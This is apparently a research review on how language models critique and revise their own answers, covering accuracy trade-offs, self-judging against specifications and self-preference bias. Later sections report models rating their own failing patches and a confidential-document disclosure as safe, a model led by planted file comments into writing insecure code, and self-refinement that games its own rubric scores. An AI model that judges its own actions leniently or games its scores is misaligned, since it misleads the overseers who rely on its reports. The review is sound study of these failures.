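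Later rounds can also do more harm, particularly when each round edits a large piece of work. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) had coding agents repeat long programming tasks up to three times with feedback from the previous attempt, so it tests revision with outside information rather than pure self-critique. The agents kept fixing more of the tests that had originally failed. But on tests that had passed before the agent started work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95 percent on its second attempt and 90 percent on its third. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell from 85 to 80 percent, while GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 95 to 100. Each of these changes is five points and may come from a single task.

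Reitich concludes that a model's correction and corruption rates depend on the particular operation and set of tasks. In one experiment, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained text that another model had written to help with the task, it broke 100. He also found that rates averaged over easy and hard problems predicted poorly once the mix changed. The difficulty of the errors matters too. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make deeper errors that resist correction. A developer who measures the rates with one prompt on last month's requests therefore can't assume they hold for this month's requests or a new model.

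### One round across 29 models

Zhang measured the effect of one extra pass on 29 models with publicly available weights. The models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The table adds the break-even level for six cases where Zhang gives full counts.

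| Model and task | Faulty first answers | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even level | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 14.2% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 13.5% | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 35.4% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 20.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 8.0% | +6.5 |
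| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, Corr2Cause | 33.4% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 7.7% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 35.8% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 11.4% | +7.3 |

In the extra pass, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right ones to wrong. Its accuracy fell because only 10.7 percent of its first answers were wrong, and corrections would have balanced new errors at 13.5 percent. Olmo corrected a much smaller share of its errors on the same questions, but its accuracy rose because it rarely changed a correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B changed almost one in five of its correct answers to wrong ones and still gained 25.5 points, because so few of its first answers were correct.

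The sign of the change necessarily agrees with the formula in every row, because the rates and the change come from the same counts. The table illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence that the rates would hold in a second round, which Zhang did not run.

Some of the measured results may also have little to do with the models' judgement. Zhang counted an answer as wrong if the program could not extract a final answer from it, so a revision could gain or lose points through formatting alone. Devstral 2 fell from 91.4 to 30.5 percent on BoolQ after revision. Guessing would score far higher on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that the program could not read many of the revised answers. In one GSM8K run, Olmo 3 7B had 533 correct answers before and after revision because the prompt instructed it to keep its answer unless it found a concrete contradiction, and the program also kept the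 old answer by default.

Published results often give only the total number of correct answers before and after revision, which hides how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones. Reitich works through an earlier test in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right, but only 183 after one round of self-correction. If the round repaired none of the 9 wrong answers, it spoiled 8 correct ones, and if it repaired all 9, it spoiled 17. Finding out whether the round made any repairs worth keeping requires a record of each answer before and after.

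### The wording of the instruction

The wording of the revision prompt also affects how many answers a model repairs and how many it spoils. Zhang gave 11 models the same BoolQ questions and the same first answers with five different instructions. The neutral one asked the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others urged the model more strongly to keep its answer, and two urged it to switch if its reasoning had any plausible weakness. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The instructions to switch led models to repair more answers but spoil even more. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, so the smaller differences between the prompts could be due to chance.

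A prompt that presses the model to find fault makes more sense when most answers are faulty. Constitutional AI's instructions to argue that an answer was harmful worked on a model that had complied with harmful requests. The same instructions could make a current model's answers to ordinary questions worse, since those answers have far less to fix.

### Revising only some answers

If revision helps some answers and hurts others, a program can try to choose which ones to revise. Zhang trained classifiers, called gates, to make this choice from the first answer alone. The gates used the model's confidence in its wording, the answer's length, and whether it had the expected format. Each gate was trained on examples labelled by whether revision had helped or harmed the answer. A gate gives better results than always revising when it blocks more harmful revisions than helpful ones, and it saves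 the computation for every revision it blocks.

| Model and task | First answers | Always revise | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate for Qwen2.5 turned a loss into a gain. For Llama 3.1 8B the gate made little difference, since nearly all the improvement came from revising. The gates for the other two models blocked too many useful revisions, and Qwen3-Coder missed a gain of more than 27 points. For each combination of model and task, Zhang also recorded a choice between never revising, always revising and using the gate. In 10 of 82 cases the chosen policy still did worse than keeping the first answers. He calls these results exploratory because his records don't always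 show that the test examples were separate from those used to build the gate.

A program can also write the revision first and then decide whether to accept it. This saves no computation but lets the program compare the two answers. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, accepting a new answer only if it scored higher than the old one worked better than always accepting it after the first round, with both Qwen models. This rule depends on a score that can tell the two answers apart. Reflect's threshold is a gate of the first type, but it needs no labelled examples because it uses the model's own scores.

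### Tasks with and without right answers

Most of these experiments used questions with a single correct answer or requirements that a program can check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks that differ in how easily a model can check its own work. In one task, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. A second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average across five models and turned a correct answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1 percent of the problems.

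On harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the share of all answers that changed from right to wrong rose as high as 13.25 percent. This happened with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, where only 35 percent of its first answers were right. The second pass spoiled 38 percent of its right answers (the harm rate) and repaired 20 percent of its wrong ones (the recovery rate). At those rates, a second pass breaks even when 66 percent of first answers are wrong. Only 65 percent were wrong, so it did slightly more harm than good. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which a model is more likely to change. Gemini 3 Pro, which started with 84 percent right on the same kind of problem, repaired 4.0 answers in every 100 and spoiled 2.9.

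Stav and colleagues also tested the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Usually many clues are reasonable and no single one is right. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so this may be a quirk of one model in one game, but it shows that a second pass can make answers worse when a model treats every answer as improvable.

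Written principles range between these extremes. A model can check "use fewer than 100 words" much as it checks a logical formula, while "be thoughtful and kind" leaves many choices open, as a Codenames clue does. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that performance levels off over repeated rounds of moral instructions. They suggest that the instructions activate moral concepts, which reduce the model's uncertainty until the concepts stabilise. This fits the formula's prediction that a loop settles, but it can settle below the level of a good first answer.

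When a principle is open to interpretation, the recovery and harm rates also depend on who decides what counts as a violation. Bell and colleagues asked 50 people to rate answers against their two difficult constitutions. The raters agreed on whether an answer broke a principle 80 percent of the time for one constitution and 85 percent for the other. When people disagree about 15 to 20 percent of the verdicts, a developer can't easily tell whether a round spoils 1 percent of sound answers.

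## How well does a model find violations in its own answers?

To repair an answer by self-critique, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault and write a better version. The recovery and harm rates for a whole round combine the effects of these three abilities. Researchers have measured the abilities separately mostly on problems with known answers, where it is clear what counts as a fault.

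### Noticing, locating and repairing an error

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested three older models on 500 of the more complex school mathematics problems in GSM8K, then ran four separate tests on only the solutions each model got wrong. In the first, the model judged whether its solution was correct. In the second, it checked the solution and corrected any errors. The third added a hint about where the error lay, taken from the model's own attempt to locate it. In the fourth, the model could check and solve again for up to three rounds.

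| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers | Noticed | Repaired | Repaired with hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

A model can correct an error that it fails to identify in a separate test. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, but it corrected 43 when the prompt asked it to check and correct them. It had judged at least 28 of those 43 solutions correct in the identification test. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified 137 errors but corrected only 45.

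The test contained no correct solutions, so it measured recall but not the false-positive rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 82 percent recall may partly reflect a tendency to label solutions wrong whether or not they are. For the same reason, the high repair rates after three rounds don't show how many correct answers those rounds would have made wrong.

The two weaker models repaired a larger share of their errors than DeepSeek-Chat did. The paper's explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper, such as misreading the problem, while a weak model makes more arithmetic slips. But DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and repaired 5. Even with a true repair rate of 28 percent, the average of the other two models, it would repair 5 or fewer about one time in eight. The evidence on types of error is also thin, because each model classified its own mistakes. DeepSeek-Chat's reported shares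 (44, 33 and 22 percent) don't match whole numbers of errors out of 30, so the labels probably cover only some of its errors.

The paper also concludes that hints about where an error is made all three models worse at repairing errors. Its figures support this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired 8 errors with a hint and 5 without. The models generated the hints themselves, so many may have pointed to the wrong step.

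### False alarms over several rounds

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, also measured false alarms. They ran eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. In each round, the model judged its own answer. If it accepted the answer, the loop ended. Otherwise, it looked for the first faulty step and tried again from there. The researchers tracked recall and specificity. Specificity is the share of correct answers that the model accepted, or 100 percent minus the false-positive rate.

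Recall rose over the rounds while specificity fell sharply. Selection probably explains part of this. Right answers that a model easily recognises leave the loop at once, so those that remain in later rounds are mostly ones it tends to misjudge. Overall accuracy at judging answers stayed between 60 and 80 percent for most models, which hid the drop in specificity.

Samanta and colleagues then took nine verdicts on each answer instead of one. Under the "any" gate, a single negative verdict triggered a revision. The majority gate required more than half to be negative, and the unanimous gate required all nine. The last column of the table applies the break-even formula from the previous section, treating the whole loop as one round.

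| Gate | Recall | Specificity | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Any of nine | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 73% |
| Majority of nine | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 67% |
| All nine | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 63% |

With any of these gates, the loop would raise accuracy only if roughly two thirds of the first answers were wrong. The strict gate spoils fewer right answers because it revises fewer answers overall, but it misses most of the wrong ones. The "any" gate catches nearly all the wrong answers but also sends more than two thirds of the right ones for revision. It still repairs only 8 percent of the wrong answers, so catching more errors helped little because the model rarely fixed them.

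Voting would work better if a model's mistakes varied at random from one verdict to the next. If each verdict independently caught 68.3 percent of wrong answers, a majority of nine would catch about 88 percent, and requiring all nine to agree would catch only about 3 percent. The measured figures were 70 and 35 percent. This comparison is rough because the figures average over models and tasks, but it suggests that a model usually makes the same mistake about the same answer each time. In that case, nine verdicts provide little more information than one, and the choice of gate mostly determines how readily the model revises.

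### Going back to the first faulty step

Samanta and colleagues propose Thought-ICS, a method that makes errors easier to locate. The model writes its solution one step at a time, and a program stores each step separately. When the model rejects a solution, it marks the first faulty step. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains.

To locate the errors, the researchers asked three stronger models to find the first faulty step in each solution. All three agreed in 51 percent of cases, and otherwise the researchers used the earliest step named. Measured against this reference, the tested models went back far enough to remove the first error in 60 to 80 percent of cases when the solution came in separate steps, but in only 30 to 45 percent when it was continuous text. The larger models did this by finding the right step rather than by always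 going back to the start. A new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed when the remaining text had no errors.

That result may explain why hints did harm in the earlier experiment. A hint that points to the wrong step leaves the real error in place, and the prompt in that experiment still included the model's entire faulty solution. Thought-ICS removes the faulty text if the model locates it correctly.

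When a program that knew the right answers sent back only the wrong solutions, Thought-ICS gained 20 to 40 percent over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Some of this gain came from writing in separate steps, which could improve answers even before any correction. Without outside help, the basic method spoiled more answers than it repaired, and the damage depended on how the loop ended. When the model accepted a solution, the loop had spoiled 2.5 percent of the answers that were right at first and repaired 6.4 percent of the wrong ones. The loop had spoiled 51 percent of the initially right answers when the model rejected a solution but then couldn't find a faulty step, and 77 percent when it ran out of rounds.

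Samanta and colleagues therefore added a rule that returns the first answer in the last two cases. With this rule, the method produced a net gain at nearly every round, and it beat Self-Refine and another self-checking method for every model except the smallest, Llama 3B. They appear to have chosen the rule after seeing these figures on the same problems, so it may do less well elsewhere. They also leave open whether the models correct themselves or benefit from a second attempt that starts at a good point. A loop with written principles could use a similar check, which would take little compute. If a model flags an answer as breaking a principle but can't point to where, the program could keep the original answer.

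### Whether the critique or the rewriting does the work

Constitutional AI is an early example of useful revisions following poor critiques. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models scored about as well without them. But when Bai and colleagues read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model, they found the revisions generally more harmless than the original answers.

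This suggests that most of the improvement came from the rewriting. The revision instruction was to remove harmful content, so the model could follow it without a correct diagnosis, much as Claude 3 Haiku repaired errors it hadn't detected. A written critique is therefore weak evidence of what was wrong with an answer or why the revision is better.

Two features of Bai and colleagues' experiment made accurate critiques less important. Most first answers were harmful, so a critic that called every answer harmful would often have been right. The experiment also measured only harmlessness, so it could not show whether an overstated critique led the model to remove something useful. In live use, most answers are sound, and the critique is often also used to decide whether to revise at all. An inaccurate critique then does damage that the experiment could not detect.

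### Self-reports and rule checks in code

Some written rules are exact enough for a program to check, so researchers can compare the program's results with the model's own report of whether it complied. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) analysed 247 runs in which one model call designed a piece of software, a second wrote the code and a third audited it. Each task came with six constraints, such as a required framework or a banned library. A program checked every constraint by searching the code for patterns.

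Claude Opus, acting as auditor, rated compliance at 96.3 percent, while the rule-based check gave 95.0 percent. Opus was more lenient in 29 of their disagreements and stricter in 11. Tang concludes that models overestimate their own compliance and that developers should rely on rules or tests instead.

The rule-based check also had faults, which seem to account for the difference. Its first version reported 73 failures in 1,482 checks. A review then found that 26 of these were false, for example because the program had matched a banned word inside a comment, which left 47 real failures. This correction raised measured compliance from 95.0 to 96.8 percent, slightly higher than Opus reported. Tang also withdrew a larger apparent gap for DeepSeek after finding that the coding platform had returned 18 identical files for different tasks. The corrected data therefore don't show that the auditor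 overstated compliance overall. The experiment is also weak evidence about self-critique in the strict sense, because it used seven combinations of models and the auditor had not necessarily written the code.

Tang's evidence is stronger on which rules models break. Their code met more than 99 percent of the ordinary constraints but only about 90 percent of those that required the model to avoid its usual way of doing something. Models could state such a rule correctly in a plan and then break it in the code, perhaps out of habit. In one task, they were supposed to style a web page with separate style files but failed to do so in 17 of 21 runs.

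### Models judging answers against published specifications

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow the documents that AI companies publish on how their models should behave. It took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generated 20 prompts for each, collected answers from 16 models and used models to judge whether each answer complied. Its main measure uses one developer's model both to write the answers and to judge them against that developer's document.

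By this measure, Anthropic's model complied 81.6 percent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 percent and Google's 64 percent. OpenAI's model found a violation in about a quarter of its own answers, so a model can reject text that it has just written. Nobody labelled all the answers independently, so the researchers can't say how many violations the judge missed or wrongly reported. They also chose the prompts to produce a mixture of compliant and non-compliant answers, so the scores don't estimate how often violations occur in normal use. Averaging the verdicts of three developers' models gave similar scores, but this comparison can't settle whether a model is more lenient towards its own text.

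Ahmed and colleagues report results by statement but not by severity. The judges did well on a statement about the visible form of refusals, which says that they should normally be one sentence and never preach. They did worse on a statement about preventing imminent harm, which tells the model to suggest safety precautions and give only generic advice. They marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save the person's life. The judges applied the wording literally and missed its purpose, though the researchers partly blamed the wording. In a critique-and-revision loop, the same reading would lead the model to delete the CPR instructions.

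*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a later test by OpenAI, with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer using the full document, the conversation and a short rubric defining compliance for that case. It scores the answer from 1 to 7 five times, and only a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, which was grading its own answers. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent.

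Guo and Wolfe note that the Model Spec should be sufficient for grading in theory, but in practice adding a rubric made the grading more accurate. People reviewed every rubric and tested it on sample answers that they had labelled as compliant or not. When the grader disagreed with a label, the cause could be the rubric, the grader or the person, and Guo and Wolfe do not report how often each was at fault. A model that critiques its own answer for a user has only the general document, without a rubric to specify which clause matters for this request or what would violate it.

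### Omissions, emphasis and long conversations

An answer can violate a principle subtly by leaving out something the principle requires, by giving a false impression through true sentences, or by contributing to a breach that emerges only over several turns of a conversation. None of these tests reports recall separately for subtle and plain violations, so they don't directly measure how much worse a model does on the subtle ones.

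The closest evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. Bai and colleagues found that models chose the better of two answers well over 90 percent of the time on an earlier set of comparisons, so they wrote 217 harder ones about subtler harms. The larger models did considerably better when they reasoned step by step before choosing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a test with three levels of difficulty, in which a model picks the answer that a constitution supports. Qwen3.6, an open model, got 92.5 percent of the 80 hardest questions right without seeing the constitution and all of them with it.

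Those results show that models often know what a constitution requires. They are weaker evidence about self-critique, because a multiple-choice question makes the fault easier to see by putting a better answer next to the worse one, while a model critiquing its own answer has to think of the better one itself. The constitution also clearly settles the questions in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, but it does not clearly settle many real requests.

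**Omissions** are difficult for a critic because, unlike a rude sentence, they leave nothing to quote. They also leave a method such as Thought-ICS no faulty step to return to. Even a critic that notices an omission may not act on it. In Bell and colleagues' example about persuading a child to do chores, Mistral noted that its answer lacked several cultural views and still gave it a passing score. A rubric helps by giving the critic specific things to look for, such as a warning that the answer must contain.

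To catch **misleading emphasis**, a critic has to consider what a reader would come to believe. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) includes a generated request from a user who has to present to a company's board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph saying, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. An answer could describe real savings at other companies and still mislead the board about what to expect, and a critic that only checks whether each sentence is true would miss the problem.

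**Breaches across several turns** can't be detected by a critic that sees only the latest answer. Suppose a tutoring app has the principle "give hints, never a full solution". A student asks five questions in a row, and each answer reveals one line of the proof, so each is a hint but together they give the full solution. Constitutional AI's critique instruction covered only the model's last answer. Ahmed and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work, and Guo and Wolfe's prompts are short conversations that they plan to extend. A developer who cares about such breaches should at least give the critic the whole conversation and ask whether the answers together break the principle.

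A program can easily catch some violations that a reader might miss. One of Tang's tasks prohibited the code from using urllib, a standard Python library. In all nine runs, Claude Opus wrote its own network code as instructed but used one part of urllib to split up web addresses. A reviewer reading the network code might well conclude that Opus had followed the rule, but a text search for "urllib" finds the violation immediately.

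### Principles that conflict

Sometimes an answer breaks one principle because it follows another. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's Model Spec. One principle says that a model asked to transform a text should change only what the user asked it to change. Another says that code meant for use should normally run without syntax errors. If a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back, fixing the error breaks the first principle and leaving it breaks the second.

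To look for conflicts between rules, Xie and colleagues split the Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal authority. They left out conflicts between levels of authority because the document ranks the levels. A model then examined each group and could report a conflict only if it described a concrete situation in which both rules applied and showed that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, of which the researchers confirmed 5 by hand and 8 were false alarms. This was still the highest precision among the six methods they compared. The method's recall is unknown because nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains.

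Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and compared how twelve models responded. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether five OpenAI models' answers to samples of these requests complied with the Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principle.

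The violation rate therefore depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' verdicts. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five models broke the specification 9.7 percent of the time by majority vote, and 49.4 percent of the time if one judge's objection was enough. A self-critic that misses a "violation" on these requests may have read the principle differently from the judge, so its recall depends on which reading is treated as correct.

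Conflicting principles also undermine the loop. One of Tang's tasks required the code to keep its styles in a separate file and also to fit into a single file. Five runs failed the style rule for this reason, and no critique could have led to an answer that satisfied both rules. In the example from the Model Spec, a critic that applies one principle per round would ask for the syntax error to be fixed in one round and put back in the next. A critic that scores every principle at once would keep finding one below the threshold until the program reached its cap. Each critique would be accurate, but the developer would have to decide which principle takes priority before another round could help.

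## Does a model judge its own text more leniently than other text?

A model may approve most of its own answers because they are good, so a researcher measuring leniency has to keep the text the same and change only its apparent author or its place in the prompt. Chat models make this easy because they receive a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled with a role, and the researcher can put the same text under any role. The user role marks what a person typed, the assistant role what the model wrote, the tool role what a program such as a calculator returned, and the system role the developer's standing instructions.

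### An error in the model's answer or in the user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, collected 2,047 wrong answers, from trivial slips to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. In one version of the test, the wrong answer stood in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same words stood in the user's message and the model replied to them. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

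1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is in the user's turn, but in only 28 when the error is in its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The average over 14 open models was 64.5 percent. None of them was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4 percent.

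Adding the word "Wait" after the error and letting the model continue reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With reasoning off, Qwen3 32B recovered from 4.5 percent of the errors in its own turn, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3 percent. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89.4 percent. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but didn't use it.

Tsui acknowledges that the size of the effect depends on the experiment's design. When models were shown errors they had actually made and left uncorrected, but presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. That is a lower bound on what they could have caught, since they may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. Every test answer was also wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often "Wait" might lead a model to abandon a right answer. The models were also not told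 to check anything, as they would be with a critique prompt.

### The same claim under different labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026), Chen, Su and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt does ask for a check. A model worked through a problem, writing its intermediate reasoning in marked "thought" blocks. The researchers inserted a wrong claim as a further thought, for example that 5 × 16 is 96. They let the model continue for two turns and kept only the problems on which it did not correct the error. Then they told it to audit its reasoning, name any wrong intermediate result and correct it before answering.

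In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's thoughts. In four other conditions, the program also placed a byte-identical copy in a new message before the audit instruction. The copy appeared as a user message, a user message starting with "Wait", the output of a calculator, or a system message tagged "memory". The experiment covered nine models, with 30 problems for each of 12 model-task combinations. A fixed model judge, Qwen2.5 72B, decided whether each response explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table gives the share of responses that did, leaving out the "Wait" condition.

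| Model and task | Own thought only | User message | Calculator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 67% | 73% | 67% | 90% |
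| Gemma 3 12B, arithmetic | 30% | 97% | – | 97% |
| Phi-4 14B, arithmetic | 20% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B, arithmetic | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 80% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple-choice deduction | 67% | 73% | 83% | 80% |

At least one new label raised the rate significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations, and in 9 after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The two clear exceptions, GPT-OSS-20B and the multiple-choice puzzles, started from high baselines. Adding the word "Wait" didn't help here, as the plain user message did at least as well in 10 combinations.

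Repeating a claim might help just by drawing attention to it, so Chen and colleagues also repeated it inside the model's thoughts. This raised Qwen2.5's rate on arithmetic only from 17 to 23 percent, compared with 70 percent for the memory message. Three prompts telling the model to distrust itself didn't work either, with rates of 3, 0 and 23 percent. The model often recalculated the answer correctly without mentioning the wrong claim.

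Chen and colleagues explain this as a failure of "addressability". Training teaches chat models to respond to input from users, tools and developers, but gives them little practice in rejecting passages of their own reasoning. On this account, the model can check the claim, but a message from outside gives it something distinct to name and reject.

The controls fit this account, but one of them complicates its emphasis on roles. When the researchers kept the system message but replaced the tag "memory" with a nonsense word, Qwen2.5 flagged only 30 percent of the claims. When they set the copy apart with brackets or similar marks, without a new role, the rate was 33 to 40 percent. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the meaning of the word "memory" rather than from the system role.

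The labels also changed how often the models flagged the inserted claims much more than how often they got the final answer right. In the baseline, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 reached the right final answer on 77 and 70 percent of the arithmetic problems, and no label changed this significantly. With the memory label, Llama flagged 87 percent of the claims but got only 57 percent of the final answers right. A critique-and-revision loop still needs the explicit flag if the program uses it to decide whether to revise. Every inserted claim was wrong, so it is unknown how many correct claims the models would have rejected under the same labels.

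### Rating an action that the model has just taken

In both experiments, most of the errors did not come from the model under test. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) also used text that the judging model had written. Ten models wrote code or acted through tools such as email, then rated how correct or risky the result was. They gave the rating in the same response, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the code or action appeared in the user's message.

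The models rated the same work as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own turn. When GPT-5 rated code patches in a new conversation, there was a 99 percent chance that a random patch that passed its tests would get a higher rating than a random patch that failed. That figure fell to 92 percent when GPT-5 gave the rating in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89 percent when it gave the rating in the same response as the patch. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for failing patches, which are what a critic most needs to catch.

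Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of its disclosure of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 in the conversation where it had disclosed them. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. In another test, comments planted in the files had led a model to write insecure code, and the model was five times as likely to approve that code in the self-attributing format.

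Telling the model who wrote a patch made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't reliably help either.

Constitutional AI adds its critique instruction to the conversation in which the model has just answered, which is the format that produced the leniency in these results. However, its instruction asks how the answer was harmful rather than whether it was, which leaves less room for a lenient verdict. Reflect puts the answer into a second prompt with the constitution, which is closer to the new-conversation format. A developer who tests a critic only on a fixed set of answers by other models may overestimate how well it judges its own. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's code, the figure stayed at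 99 percent even in the self-attributing formats.

### Where the leniency comes from

One explanation is the training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "however", in public data sets for fine-tuning. The median example contained none in the sets for ordinary chat models, but 30 and 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, and its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. Nearly all the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model became better at correction in mathematics, which suggests that it learned a habit rather than facts.

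A second possible explanation is **commitment to what is already in the context**. On problems that Qwen2.5 could solve, it adopted a wrong claim from its own thoughts 83 percent of the time, but an identical claim from an outside source at most 3 percent of the time. Tsui found signs of this in the internal activity of two small models. Tsui measured how that activity differed when the same error appeared in the assistant's turn rather than the user's. Subtracting this difference while the models processed errors in their own turn made them correct more errors, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect. Adding "Wait" also led to more corrections but didn't move the activity in this direction, so at least two separate processes seem to be involved.

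A model's **recognition of its own text** could explain why Khullar and colleagues found the strongest effect when the model really had written the text. Commitment alone would not explain this. They cite earlier work which found that GPT-4 can recognise its own writing, and that models favour text they find predictable, as their own text always is. If so, a model might also favour text from a closely related model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) supports this for models that judge text about images. The judge favoured the other model's output in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen-based models. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that models scored their own feedback higher, and teaching assistants' feedback lower, than human experts did. It attributes this to familiarity, which would also weaken a check by a different but similar model.

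But these studies compare different texts, so a model may prefer its own answer because it is better or because the model can't tell which is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for the model's inability to tell by using a baseline from models of similar ability. On mathematics problems, the correction removed almost 99 percent of the measured self-preference on average, though Qwen2.5 72B still favoured itself by 20 points, down from 54. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, self-preference remained significant in 7 of 11 models. Recognition is therefore a real cause of self-preference, but a smaller one than the raw comparisons suggest.

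### Misread criteria and rising scores

A model can also be lenient for reasons unrelated to authorship. If it misreads "be concise" as allowing three paragraphs, it will approve three-paragraph answers no matter whose they are labeled as or which conversation it judges them in. Samanta and colleagues found that nine verdicts on one answer usually shared the same mistake, which is consistent with this.

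In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 act as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. Over five rounds, the judge scored each draft against a written rubric and the author revised it. People scored every draft with the same rubric. GPT-3.5's scores for its own drafts rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell at the end. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a measure of success without achieving the success it stands for.

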